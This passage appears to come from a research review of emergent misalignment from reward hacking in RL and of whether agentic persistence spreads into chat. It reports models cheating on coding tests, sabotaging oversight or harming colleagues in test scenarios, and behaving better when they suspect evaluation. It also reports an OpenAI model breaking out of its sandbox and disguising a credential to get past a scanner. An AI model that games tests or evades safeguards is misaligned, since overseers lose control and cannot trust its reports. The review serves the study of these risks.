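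The researchers say the result is almost no evidence against RL causing this kind of misalignment in future models. They had trouble finding good settings for Kimi, and GPT-OSS began to produce random text in a small share of attempts late in its run. They discarded that part of the run, but earlier versions of the model might have had subtler faults. One commenter said that several private attempts to cause emergent misalignment by teaching cheating through RL had failed before the Anthropic study and gone unpublished. If so, the published results make the effect look more reliable than it is.

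### The UK institute's reproduction

In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute published *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, an attempt to reproduce the Anthropic study with open models and tools. They trained the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, whose developers publish their training data and intermediate checkpoints, and the 20-billion- and 120-billion-parameter versions of GPT-OSS. The tasks were difficult programming-contest problems with three known exploits.

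The models learned about the exploits in one of two ways. In the prompted version, the system prompt included a description of the exploits and a request not to use them. In the document version, the model first trained on about 70,000 synthetic articles, blog posts and papers that described the exploits, and the RL prompts didn't mention them. Most of the prompted models learned to cheat. In the document version, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

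The table gives misalignment rates for some of the runs. The first two tests are questions about the model's views and wishes, so they resemble conversation. The other two measure whether the model, in a workplace scenario, interferes with plans to monitor it or harms a colleague to serve its own interests.

| Run | Standard questions | Other alignment questions | Oversight scenario | Colleague scenario | Overall score |
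|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |
| Olmo 32B, prompted | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7% | 27% | 6.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompted | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18% | 4% | 4.1% |

In each row, the four rates add up to about six times the overall score, so the overall score seems to be an average that includes two more tests on which the models scored about zero. A model can therefore have an overall score of 12.8% even with a rate of 65% on one test.

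Runs that differed only in random seed gave quite different results, such as 65% and 39% on the colleague scenario, so conclusions drawn from training a single model could depend on the seed.

The conversational rates were much lower and varied less. To find out how much of the misalignment came from cheating, the researchers also trained control models in the same environment with the exploits disabled. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo trained on documents was significantly more misaligned overall than its control. The comparison was less clear for the smaller model, because its control had also become slightly more misaligned. The colleague scenario accounted for most of the increase in both models. RL on coding tasks seems to have changed what these models did in scenarios that gave them a job and a motive, but to have had little effect on how they answered questions.

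In the prompted runs, Olmo 7B had an overall score of 4.0% without a KL penalty and 4.3% with one. The researchers told a reader that the model hadn't learned to cheat without the penalty. If so, only one of the two models learned to cheat, yet their scores are nearly equal, so something else in the training must explain the scores. However, an appendix to the same work describes similar rates of cheating with and without the penalty, so the model may have learned to cheat in both runs.

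### What the judges counted

Some of the misalignment reported in early tests came from grading errors. When Golechha and colleagues applied the Anthropic study's tests to open models, the original judges often marked weak answers as misaligned. One judge marked a model as misaligned for saying that it had no goals. Another mistook garbled reasoning for strategic thinking. A third gave helpful advice on firearm safety only 17 points out of 100 for alignment. Philosophical discussion of self-preservation also counted against a model, even if the model rejected the idea.

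These errors matter most after RL, which can make a model's text less coherent. A model that had learned to cheat and begun to ramble could seem to have developed a malicious character. The researchers therefore dropped two of the tests and replaced the separate judges with one language model, Claude Opus 4.6. They told it to flag only clear signs of things like evil intent, power-seeking, deception or deliberate harm.

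Yudelson and Ivanov used a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. False alarms can't explain the near-zero rates they found, since false alarms would have raised those rates. Missed problems are more of a concern, because a judge that checks for evil intent will pass a model that has only become pushier or less candid, and a chat user would be more likely to encounter those changes.

The models may also behave better when they suspect a test. Telling one misaligned Olmo model in its prompt that it was being evaluated reduced misalignment more than telling it to act ethically. Golechha and colleagues treat this result cautiously because they compared only two models and the differences were small.

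### A model that reasons about its score

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) looks for a misaligned persona during part of the RL that produced o3, a commercial model, before it had any safety training. Metagaming means reasoning about scoring or oversight outside the situation the model has been given, such as whether a hidden check will follow. It became more common over this stage of training. In alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model said it might be facing such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks were alignment tests.

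The researchers found no case in which the model took on a misaligned persona, such as the "bad boy" that Wang and colleagues saw in o3-mini. They also found no misaligned answers to the standard questions or to a set of questions about goals. But the same model often took misaligned actions in agent tests, at a rate that was high from the start and showed no clear net change over this stage.

Successful reward hacking stayed very rare throughout the training that OpenAI examined, so this finding is weaker evidence about the effects of cheating than it first appears. If cheating teaches a model that it has a bad character, this model had little opportunity to learn that.

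In the discussion of Yudelson and Ivanov's work, one of the OpenAI researchers observed that when the model took a misaligned action, it often seemed to persuade itself that the action was acceptable, much as an inoculation prompt would. A model that does this might learn to cheat without learning that it is malicious. This explanation fits GPT-OSS poorly, because GPT-OSS plainly called its behaviour cheating and still didn't become misaligned.

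Metagaming, which grows during RL, turns up very rarely in ordinary conversation. In samples of real traffic, OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns and 0.01% of internal Codex conversations. These figures use different units and probably different models, so they don't show that metagaming is more common in chat. Some of the released model's metagaming may come from other stages of training, because the rate rose after this stage in one test and fell sharply in another.

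### A case where the change did spread

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) present the strongest recent evidence on the other side. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so correct programs would fail and cheating ones could pass. The system prompt included hints about two exploits. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so nearly all the time.

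Misalignment rose at about the same point in training as cheating did. It didn't rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. The misalignment score averaged ten measures: eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in Petri's conversations, and versions of the oversight and colleague scenarios. When the prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this case, the models still cheated but ended up about as well aligned as models that hadn't learned to cheat.

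Yudelson and Ivanov also used Petri and found no change, so the choice of tests doesn't fully explain the disagreement. But Jose and Stastny kept only the eight Petri measures that were relevant and differed between models, which makes it easier to find a difference.

They mainly wanted to see whether a model could learn in advance that cheating is acceptable. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix faults. The model then praised reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating. After RL, it was more misaligned than the models that had never seen the documents. The four document-trained runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five others between 0.25 and 0.36. There are 126 ways to pick four runs out of nine, so if the documents had no effect, the probability that the document-trained runs would have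 the four highest scores is 1/126, or about 0.008.

This fits poorly with a simple version of the persona selection model, in which the language model's stated view of an act should determine what the act implies about its character. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents changed what the model says about cheating but left intact, or perhaps strengthened, a deeper association between cheating and bad character.

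A second experiment fits the persona selection model much better. The researchers wrote about 19,000 documents describing reward-hacking AI systems as preferring consequentialist answers to ethical questions, meaning answers that judge an act by its results. Learning to cheat through RL had hardly affected how often Llama reasoned this way. After training on the documents as well as RL, it gave consequentialist reasons substantially more often. The documents alone did not have this effect.

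In this experiment, training on code changed the model's answers to moral dilemmas that had nothing to do with code. The model had learned from text that cheats reason in a certain way, and after it learned to cheat on coding tasks, it began to reason that way too. Learning only a set of coding tricks wouldn't have produced this change. The model seems to have learned something about itself in one setting and applied it in another, as the shared-character view predicts. However, the researchers deliberately taught the model to associate cheating with that reasoning, and they used only one model and one set of tasks. The experiment shows that training on code can affect conversation in this way, but not how much it normally does.

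### Whether some models are immune

Models that resist becoming misaligned under supervised fine-tuning don't always resist it under RL. The results therefore don't fit perhaps the simplest explanation for the disagreement, that some models are inherently easier to misalign than others.

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After RL on exploitable coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Misaligned (Yudelson and Ivanov) | No clear change (Yudelson and Ivanov) |
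| GPT-OSS-120b | Misaligned (Yudelson and Ivanov); no consistent effect (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*) | No clear change (Yudelson and Ivanov); very small increase (Golechha and colleagues) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | No consistent effect (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*) | Broadly misaligned (Jose and Stastny) |
| Olmo 32B | Overall score up by about 4 points (Golechha and colleagues) | Overall score of about 6%, mostly from workplace scenarios (Golechha and colleagues) |

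Llama's behavior in conversation held up after training on insecure code but worsened after RL, and the reverse was true of Kimi. Supervised fine-tuning of GPT-OSS-120b produced different results in different studies. The effect must depend on the combination of model and training method, so a developer couldn't use the insecure-code test to find out whether a model is safe to train on coding tasks.

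A commenter proposed that models without reasoning training are more likely to become misaligned. This fits the table fairly well, since Llama and the Olmo checkpoints had no such training, while Kimi and GPT-OSS are reasoning models. The smaller GPT-OSS model is a partial exception, at 18% on the oversight scenario. Yudelson and Ivanov had expected the opposite, and no one has yet given a good reason why reasoning should protect a model. The commenter suggested testing the idea directly by running the same tasks on a non-reasoning version of Qwen or GPT.

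### Varied tasks and prior knowledge of cheating

Golechha and colleagues had only three exploits, which a model can memorise. They thought a wider range would force it to learn a general habit of seeking reward, which would be more likely to involve its persona. Yudelson and Ivanov had the same intuition when they designed their varied tasks, but after seeing the results they suggested that variety might have the opposite effect. A model might come to represent itself as a cheat if one or two tricks always work, but learn each trick as a separate technique if there are dozens.

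Across the three open studies, the most varied tasks produced the least misalignment. But the studies differ in many other ways, and Yudelson and Ivanov doubt that their tasks were more varied than Anthropic's. They also admit they came up with the explanation afterwards. To test it, a researcher could train copies of one model on two, ten and fifty exploits, and stop training each copy when it reaches the same rate of cheating.

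One reader's experiment suggests that some Olmo models had learned very little beyond the tricks themselves. The reader took a released checkpoint, deleted its reasoning and let it write the answer. The model could no longer solve the problem but still cheated in all 20 attempts, so the cheating seems to have been automatic rather than deliberate.

The kind of task may matter as well as the number. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how far test prompts lay from the training data in the original model's activations. In all twelve settings tested, the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less misaligned when the prompt was farther from that data. For three of the four datasets, a prompt's distance was also related to how open-ended it was, which makes the cause harder to isolate. If the pattern holds for RL, training only on code should affect a conversation about code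 more than one about a marriage. Distance can't be the whole explanation, because all of these teams trained mainly on code.

Earlier training on documents about cheating could also explain some of the difference. A model trained on descriptions of reward hacking may treat the tricks as one trait and associate that trait with bad characters. Yudelson and Ivanov used no such documents and gave no hints, so their models might have learned the tricks without identifying them as reward hacking.

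Documents can add to the effect. They made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120b more misaligned even before RL, and they worsened Llama's misalignment after RL. But they aren't necessary, since Llama became misaligned with only hints in the prompt. Hints might have the same effect as documents by naming the exploits, though that doesn't easily explain why GPT-OSS's character on the tests stayed the same. Its output described its own behaviour as cheating, and it kept cheating despite a prompt stating that cheating is misaligned.

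### Training settings and earlier safety training

The RL settings explain less. Golechha and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, led Olmo to write honest-looking reasoning and then cheat, and that these runs showed less misalignment. They suggest that a model that doesn't reason about the exploit has memorised it and learns less about itself. On this explanation, Yudelson and Ivanov should have seen more misalignment than they did, because they used no KL penalty and GPT-OSS discussed its cheating openly.

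Too little training is also an unlikely cause, at least for GPT-OSS, which had learned to cheat robustly. It is harder to rule out for Llama, which trained for only 24 steps. Jose and Stastny point out that once a model cheats successfully on every attempt at a problem, all the attempts get the same score, so it can learn almost nothing more from comparing them. Misalignment in their document-trained models levelled off at that point. Longer training on tasks a model has already learned to exploit would therefore add little.

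RL in general can also affect behavior outside the training tasks. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and reported improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training. The effects of coding RL may differ because a passing test can reinforce whatever behavior produced the pass, whereas a score for good character reinforces that character directly.

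Earlier safety training is harder to rule out. A commenter suggested that developers may have weakened the link between cheating and malice by rewarding good conduct during the models' original RL. Moonshot AI scored Kimi K2.5 for helpfulness and similar qualities in agent work, and OpenAI probably did something comparable with GPT-OSS. The Olmo checkpoints in the UK study, which had only supervised training, showed more misalignment than GPT-OSS-120b. Wang and colleagues' results with o3-mini also support this explanation, since the version without safety training became more misaligned under RL.

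But Llama had been through Meta's full post-training and still changed, and the safety training in Kimi and GPT-OSS didn't protect them from supervised fine-tuning. Safety training may protect a model only against what it learns from its own attempts. If earlier training has made malicious reasoning very rare, the model will seldom produce any while searching for an exploit, so RL has little of it to reinforce, whereas in supervised fine-tuning the training data already contains the bad answers.

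The same commenter also suggested that a newer model that learns to cheat could take after a coding agent that reward-hacks but otherwise behaves well, instead of a villain, because such agents are now common and people write about them online. This would follow from the persona selection model, and the commenter thought it possible for Kimi but unlikely for GPT-OSS.

### The consistent-persona hypothesis

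Another commenter proposed that models differ in how consistent their personas are across very different contexts. A model with a consistent persona should be harder to jailbreak, because an unusual prompt is less likely to bring out a different character. It should also show broader emergent misalignment, because whatever changes its character in one context changes it in the others. The commenter guessed that Claude models have more consistent personas than the open models.

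The earlier formula for the three workers shows that two models could learn the same thing from coding and still differ about sixfold in their probability of malice in chat. After one example of unasked cheating, the coding character had a 0.41 probability of being malicious. If the chance s that the same character speaks in chat is 0.9, the probability of malice in chat is 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 0.37. If s is 0.1, it is about 0.06.

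Golechha and colleagues similarly suspect that emergent misalignment requires a step from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model", and that a model with a weak sense of self may not take it. Many open models have trouble giving their own name.

A co-author of the RL-only study replied to the commenter that the supervised results complicate this picture, since the same models did become broadly misaligned after supervised training. Consistency might matter more in RL, where the model learns from its own attempts, which come from its existing character.

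The hypothesis explains the UK results better than it explains Yudelson and Ivanov's. Olmo's behavior changed a good deal in workplace scenarios but only a little on conversational questions, as we would expect if the changed agent were only loosely connected to the chat speaker. Kimi and GPT-OSS showed no clear change even in agent scenarios, which are closer to coding than conversation is. Either their personas would have to differ from one kind of agent work to another, or the coding character never became malicious and there was nothing to carry over.

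Nobody seems to have measured consistency and checked whether it predicts the spread. Olmo would suit this test because its early checkpoints are public. Researchers could train one copy extensively in a single, stable character and leave another without that training, confirm that the first is harder to jailbreak, and then teach both to cheat on the same coding tasks. If the hypothesis is right, the copy with the steadier character should change more in conversation.

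## Whether persistence and long-range goals would reach conversation

Nearly all of these experiments measured malice, cheating or style. Persistence is harder to study because it is usually a virtue. Developers want an agent to try again after a failed test, and someone grading a single chat reply will rarely see persistence as a fault. It becomes a problem in conversation when the Assistant keeps working towards something the user no longer wants. Suppose a woman asks for help with a letter to the husband she is divorcing, then says she would rather wait. An assistant that treats her hesitation the way a coding agent treats a failed test will keep trying to get the letter written.

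Having long-range goals involves more than persistence, which means continuing after a setback. A model with a long-range goal chooses what to say now in order to affect what happens much later.

### Credit for later rewards

If a developer scores each chat reply separately, the credit that RL gives a reply at turn t is just its own reward, r_t. In agent training, the credit for an action also includes the rewards that follow it:

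G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + … = Σ γᵏ r_(t+k).

The discount γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a coding task takes 40 steps and earns a reward of 1 at the last step. Opening the right file at step 5 gets credit of 1 if γ = 1, about 0.70 if γ = 0.99, and none if γ = 0, which amounts to the chat objective. The sum of discounted rewards ends with the task, so even agent training gives no direct credit for planning beyond that point.

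The chat objective neither rewards nor penalises steering the user over many turns. If graders give a reply the same score whether or not it sets up later persuasion, chat training doesn't push the model towards or away from such steering.

Because both kinds of training change the same weights, an update that reinforces persistence in agent work also changes the log-probability of persistence in chat, by approximately

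ηA · ⟨∇ log π(persist in chat), ∇ log π(persist in agent work)⟩.

Here η is the learning rate, A is how much better the attempt scored than the model's other attempts, and each gradient ∇ is the change to the weights that would most increase persistence in that setting. The product is positive if similar changes increase persistence in both settings, and zero if persistence depends on unrelated weights in each. Where chat reward does not depend on persistence, agent training can therefore determine how persistent the model is in chat, even if agent tasks are a small part of the data. Persistence could carry over this way, but the amount depends on the overlap between the two gradients, which no published study seems to have measured for persistence.

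There is some evidence that RL leaves alone what its reward ignores. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight model built mainly for coding and agent work, models the spread of a behaviour during RL as

dL/dt ≈ 2c · g · π(1 − π).

In this equation, π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, L is the log-odds of π, c is a constant for the training recipe, and g is how many standard deviations higher those attempts score than the alternatives. When g is near zero, the behaviour stays about as common as it was before RL. The company fitted c on a single run, and a version of the equation for reward then predicted the gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler prediction based on the best score the model could reach in several attempts. The equation for behaviours also predicted whether particular bad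 habits would grow or shrink under different rewards. These results don't test whether habits carry over from agent work to chat.

Real chat training can reward more than the current reply, so it could teach a model to steer conversations even without agent tasks. A grader may like replies that end with an offer of more help, which rewards a mild form of steering within a single turn. Reflection AI also trained its model on conversations in which the assistant works with a user towards a goal over several turns.

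### The argument in five premises

To get from the shared weights to a chatbot that steers its users, the argument needs five premises:

1. Agent training rewards persistence.
2. The model stores that persistence as a trait of character, and not only as a skill for certain tasks.
3. The same character speaks in chat.
4. Chat training doesn't remove the trait.
5. In chat, the trait takes the form of influencing the user.

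Even if each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be only about a 33% chance that all five were true. However, the chatbot could still become pushier if persistence spread without becoming part of the character, as ChatGPT's mentions of goblins probably did.

### What agent training rewards

The evidence that agent training rewards persistence is fairly good. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents with different numbers of attempts and different step limits. It attributes the gains from RL mainly to carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors, since the trained agents didn't consistently choose better individual actions. Their advantage could shrink or reverse when they had fewer steps. That makes sense if much of what they had learned was how to keep going, which helps little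 when few steps remain.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained to work on its own for very long periods. During one evaluation, the company told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the model instead followed the public benchmark's instructions to submit them on GitHub. When its sandbox blocked the submission, the model spent an hour finding a vulnerability and then submitted the results anyway. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

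In another case, the model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions when a security scanner blocked it for using an access credential. It split the credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together while the program ran. It told the user it was doing this to get around the scanner. OpenAI suspended internal access to the model, then restored limited access after training it further and adding a monitor that reviews whole runs.

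In these cases, a model designed for long tasks persisted where older models stopped. They don't show whether agent training caused this, because OpenAI doesn't compare two versions of the model that differ only in that training.

### A trait or a skill

The model that found a way out of its sandbox was both better at finding vulnerabilities than its predecessors and more willing to look for them. An able agent has good reason to keep trying when its next attempt may well succeed, so persistence alone doesn't show that it is stubborn. Researchers could separate ability from stubbornness by giving the agent a task that it can recognise as impossible. An agent that had only become more skilled should recognise this and stop, while one with a persistent character should keep trying longer than the evidence justifies.

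In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) looked for persistence inside Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, along with autonomy, eagerness to use tools, attitude to risk, and deference. For each trait, he wrote pairs of prompts to bring it out or suppress it, trained a probe on the model's activations to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, and turned the probe into a steering direction. He then ran the model through 50 agent scenarios with each direction added at various strengths.

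Steering with the autonomy direction worked well. At one strength, the model asked the user something an average of 0.12 times per scenario, down from 1.04, and its calls to other tools rose from 0.30 to 2.10. Persistence had the weakest probe of the five (R² = 0.56), and steering with the persistence direction didn't significantly change behaviour at any strength. All five directions mainly affected whether the model acted alone or deferred to the user.

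Agent training might therefore carry into chat a general readiness to act without asking, rather than a separate trait of persistence. But the scenarios lasted at most five turns, and Yap measured persistence by counting turns, so a more persistent model had little room to show it. Persistence might also depend on several directions that one linear probe would miss.

A much larger survey seems at first to support the character-trait explanation. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) extracted persona vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Nine of the traits concerned agent work: resourceful, opportunistic, context-aware, adaptable, collaborative, autonomous, goal-oriented, curious and ethical. They called a trait "natural" if a judge model scored it at least 70 out of 100 without steering and steering raised the score by no more than 10 points.

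| Group of traits | Natural in Qwen3-8B | Average gain from steering | Natural in gpt-oss-20b | Average gain from steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic (9) | 9 | 3.8 | 9 | 2.4 |
| Elementary teaching (8) | 6 | 8.1 | 7 | 3.7 |
| Clinician (17) | 6 | 18.4 | 6 | 11.6 |
| Generic, such as sarcasm (19) | 3 | 21.4 | 7 | 11.3 |

All nine agentic traits were natural in both models, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that these traits are part of the models' default way of working. This would support the argument, since a trait of the default character should also be present in chat.

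However, the test doesn't show that agent training carries persistence and long-range goals into conversation. The prompts for these traits described agent tasks, such as what to do when a teammate agent stops work close to a deadline, so the scores reflect how a model says it would handle agent work. Each test was a single reply, so the model had no chance to steer a user over several turns. A trait that scores 95 can gain at most 5 points, so the label "natural" partly reflects the scale's upper limit. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, was also one of the two models tested. Most importantly, the researchers didn't compare either model with a version that had no agent training, so ordinary training in helpfulness could have made both models goal-oriented.

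### From the agent to the chat speaker

Several models that learned to cheat through RL on coding tasks talked much as they had before, but persistence may be more likely to reach chat because it suits the Assistant better than cheating does. In *Story Imprinting*, the Assistant picked up more habits from characters who resembled it, and a diligent agent resembles a helpful chat assistant more than a dishonest one does. The chat data also gives the model less reason to treat the diligent agent and the chat assistant as different characters, since kind, honest replies are weak evidence of how persistent the speaker is.

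The reverse transfer, from chat training to agent work, seems poor in at least one respect. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested 19 open-weight models on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but easy to carry out dangerously. In one, the user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without saying by how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and changed the record.

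All 19 models typically acted at the first opportunity, though they could have checked or asked first. Plaut suggests that developers' safety training may not transfer to complex agent tasks. If a single cautious character spoke in both settings, one might expect the agent to hesitate more. But the models may not have learned this kind of caution in any setting, because chat safety training mostly teaches them to refuse harmful requests, and raising a dose isn't a harmful request. Plaut relies on earlier studies for the comparison with chat and didn't test the same models there.

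Reflection AI reports the closest case of a habit moving from agent training into conversation. In 59% of its general tool-use tasks, the assistant had to question a simulated user, and these tasks averaged about 13 turns and 30 tool calls. After training on multi-turn tool-use data, the model also asked needless follow-up questions in other conversational tasks. This is only modest support for the argument about persistence. The training already included a user to talk to, so the change in setting was smaller than it would be between terminal work and a chat about a divorce. Asking a question is also closer to deferring to the user than to persisting, and the habit could have spread without a change of character.

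### What later training leaves in place

Reflection AI reduced the needless questions by adding penalties for them, so developers can remove a habit that their graders detect. The company's equation suggests that rare habits take longer to remove. The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 for a behaviour that appears in half of all attempts but about 0.01 for one that appears in 1% of them, so the same penalty lowers the log-odds of the rare behaviour about 25 times more slowly. If the Assistant becomes pushy only after 20 turns and the training conversations end after ten, the penalty has no effect on that behaviour.

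Traits that later training doesn't penalise may last. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with small image-reading networks that move through mazes. They trained each agent to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, then trained copies of these agents to reach a second object. For the main analysis, they tested 108 agents in mazes with pairs of objects, including colours and shapes the agents had never seen.

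The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. In about 90% of the pairs held out for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often. Agents still valued features of their first goal after the second stage of training, even when the new goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more, and they learned to value the new goal's other feature less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the two stages could significantly change an agent's final preferences.

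A likely reason is that agents already heading for crosses will reach a black cross without learning to seek out black. Similarly, if a model already earns good chat scores by pushing each request through to completion, chat training may teach it little about following the user's pace. This is only an analogy, because the maze agents have no language and play no characters. The old goal was also absent during the second stage, so nothing discouraged the agents from pursuing it, whereas chat graders may well mark down a pushy reply.

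Plaut tested the order of training in language-model agents. He used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, to make four models either safer or more helpful on ToolEmu, and then trained them for the other quality. He measured how much of the safety gain survived as

(safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only).

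A value of 1 means the later helpfulness training undid none of the safety training, and 0 means it undid all of it. The average was 0.84. Plaut had expected a much lower average, since earlier studies of chat had found safety training easy to undo.

When the order was reversed and safety training came second, only 4% to 11% of the earlier gain in helpfulness remained, depending on a training setting, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. Helpfulness here meant completing the task regardless of risk, which is closer to persistence than safety is. If persistence responds to training as helpfulness did, later safety training could remove nearly all of it.

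But both stages used the same kind of agent task, so the experiment doesn't show whether caution learned in chat would have the same effect on a habit learned in agent work. The experiment also didn't use RL, and Plaut hasn't ruled out that his helpfulness training was simply weak.

Some developers now keep the two kinds of training partly apart. Reflection AI trained one copy of its model as an expert in agent work and another for conversation, safety and accuracy, then trained the final model to learn from both. This could shield conversation from some of the rewards for persistence. However, about 58% of the examples that the conversational copy imitated before RL were shared with the agent expert, including software engineering and terminal work, so habits from agent work could still have reached it.

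### Persistence directed at a user

If persistence did reach chat, users might welcome it, because the Assistant might search longer for an obscure fact or try a third way of explaining a proof. Persistence could lead it to steer someone only if it had a goal that the person stood in the way of, and conversations often don't give it one. In agent work, the prompt usually states the goal, and the obstacles are things like faulty code or a blocked command.

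Such a goal would most likely come from the user's own earlier request. If a user asked for help writing a letter and later said "I'd rather wait", the Assistant would only have to give the first request more weight. The model that submitted its results to GitHub made a similar mistake when it followed a benchmark's general instructions over the specific ones it had received. Training would have to do more to produce other goals. For example, the Assistant might want the user to accept its advice, or the model might try to prolong the conversation, as in the engagement example that Marks and colleagues use for their router view.

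Some of what looks like persistence may be forgetting. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. An assistant that brings up the letter again in turn 30 may have lost track of what the user said in turn 5. The user would be just as annoyed, but the remedy would be to improve the assistant's memory rather than change its character.

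Goals that extend over weeks are less likely to come from agent training. Training gives an action no credit for what happens after the task ends, so a model that has learned to finish tasks hasn't been rewarded for changing what a person will want next month. It might still generalise from long tasks to longer ones, but none of these experiments show a chat model doing so.

Chatbots do seem to lead conversations more than they used to. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to classify 825,000 turns of conversation from December 2022 to January 2026, donated by 300 ChatGPT users. The user followed a suggestion from the model in 18.3% of turns and did not follow one in 24.6%. The model made no suggestion in the rest. Before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, users followed at least one suggestion in about 11% of conversations. Afterwards the share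 rose to almost 50%.

Agent training probably didn't start this rise, since GPT-4o came out months before OpenAI's first reasoning model. Graders who like helpful offers or changes in what people used ChatGPT for could have caused it. Karnam and colleagues also count any proposal about how to continue as steering, which would include an offer to put the answer in a table. They found that conversations with steering had become longer, but a longer conversation gives the user more chances to follow a suggestion.

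No published study appears to have measured how much a chat model steers its users before and after agentic training. The donated conversations could help answer the narrower question of whether newer models repeat ignored suggestions more often than older ones. They contain roughly 200,000 turns in which the user passed over a suggestion, and researchers could count how often the model then repeated it. Frequent repetition would point to persistence, because a model with only a general habit of making offers should move on to a different suggestion.

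A developer would need two versions of a model to find out whether agent training is responsible, both with the same chat training but only one also trained on agent tasks. Simulated users could ask each version for help with a plan, then drop the plan at a fixed turn. In half of the conversations, a note before each later reply could remind the model of the user's decision. If the reminder stopped the agent-trained version from returning to the plan, that version had probably forgotten the decision. If it kept returning anyway, persistence would be the better explanation.
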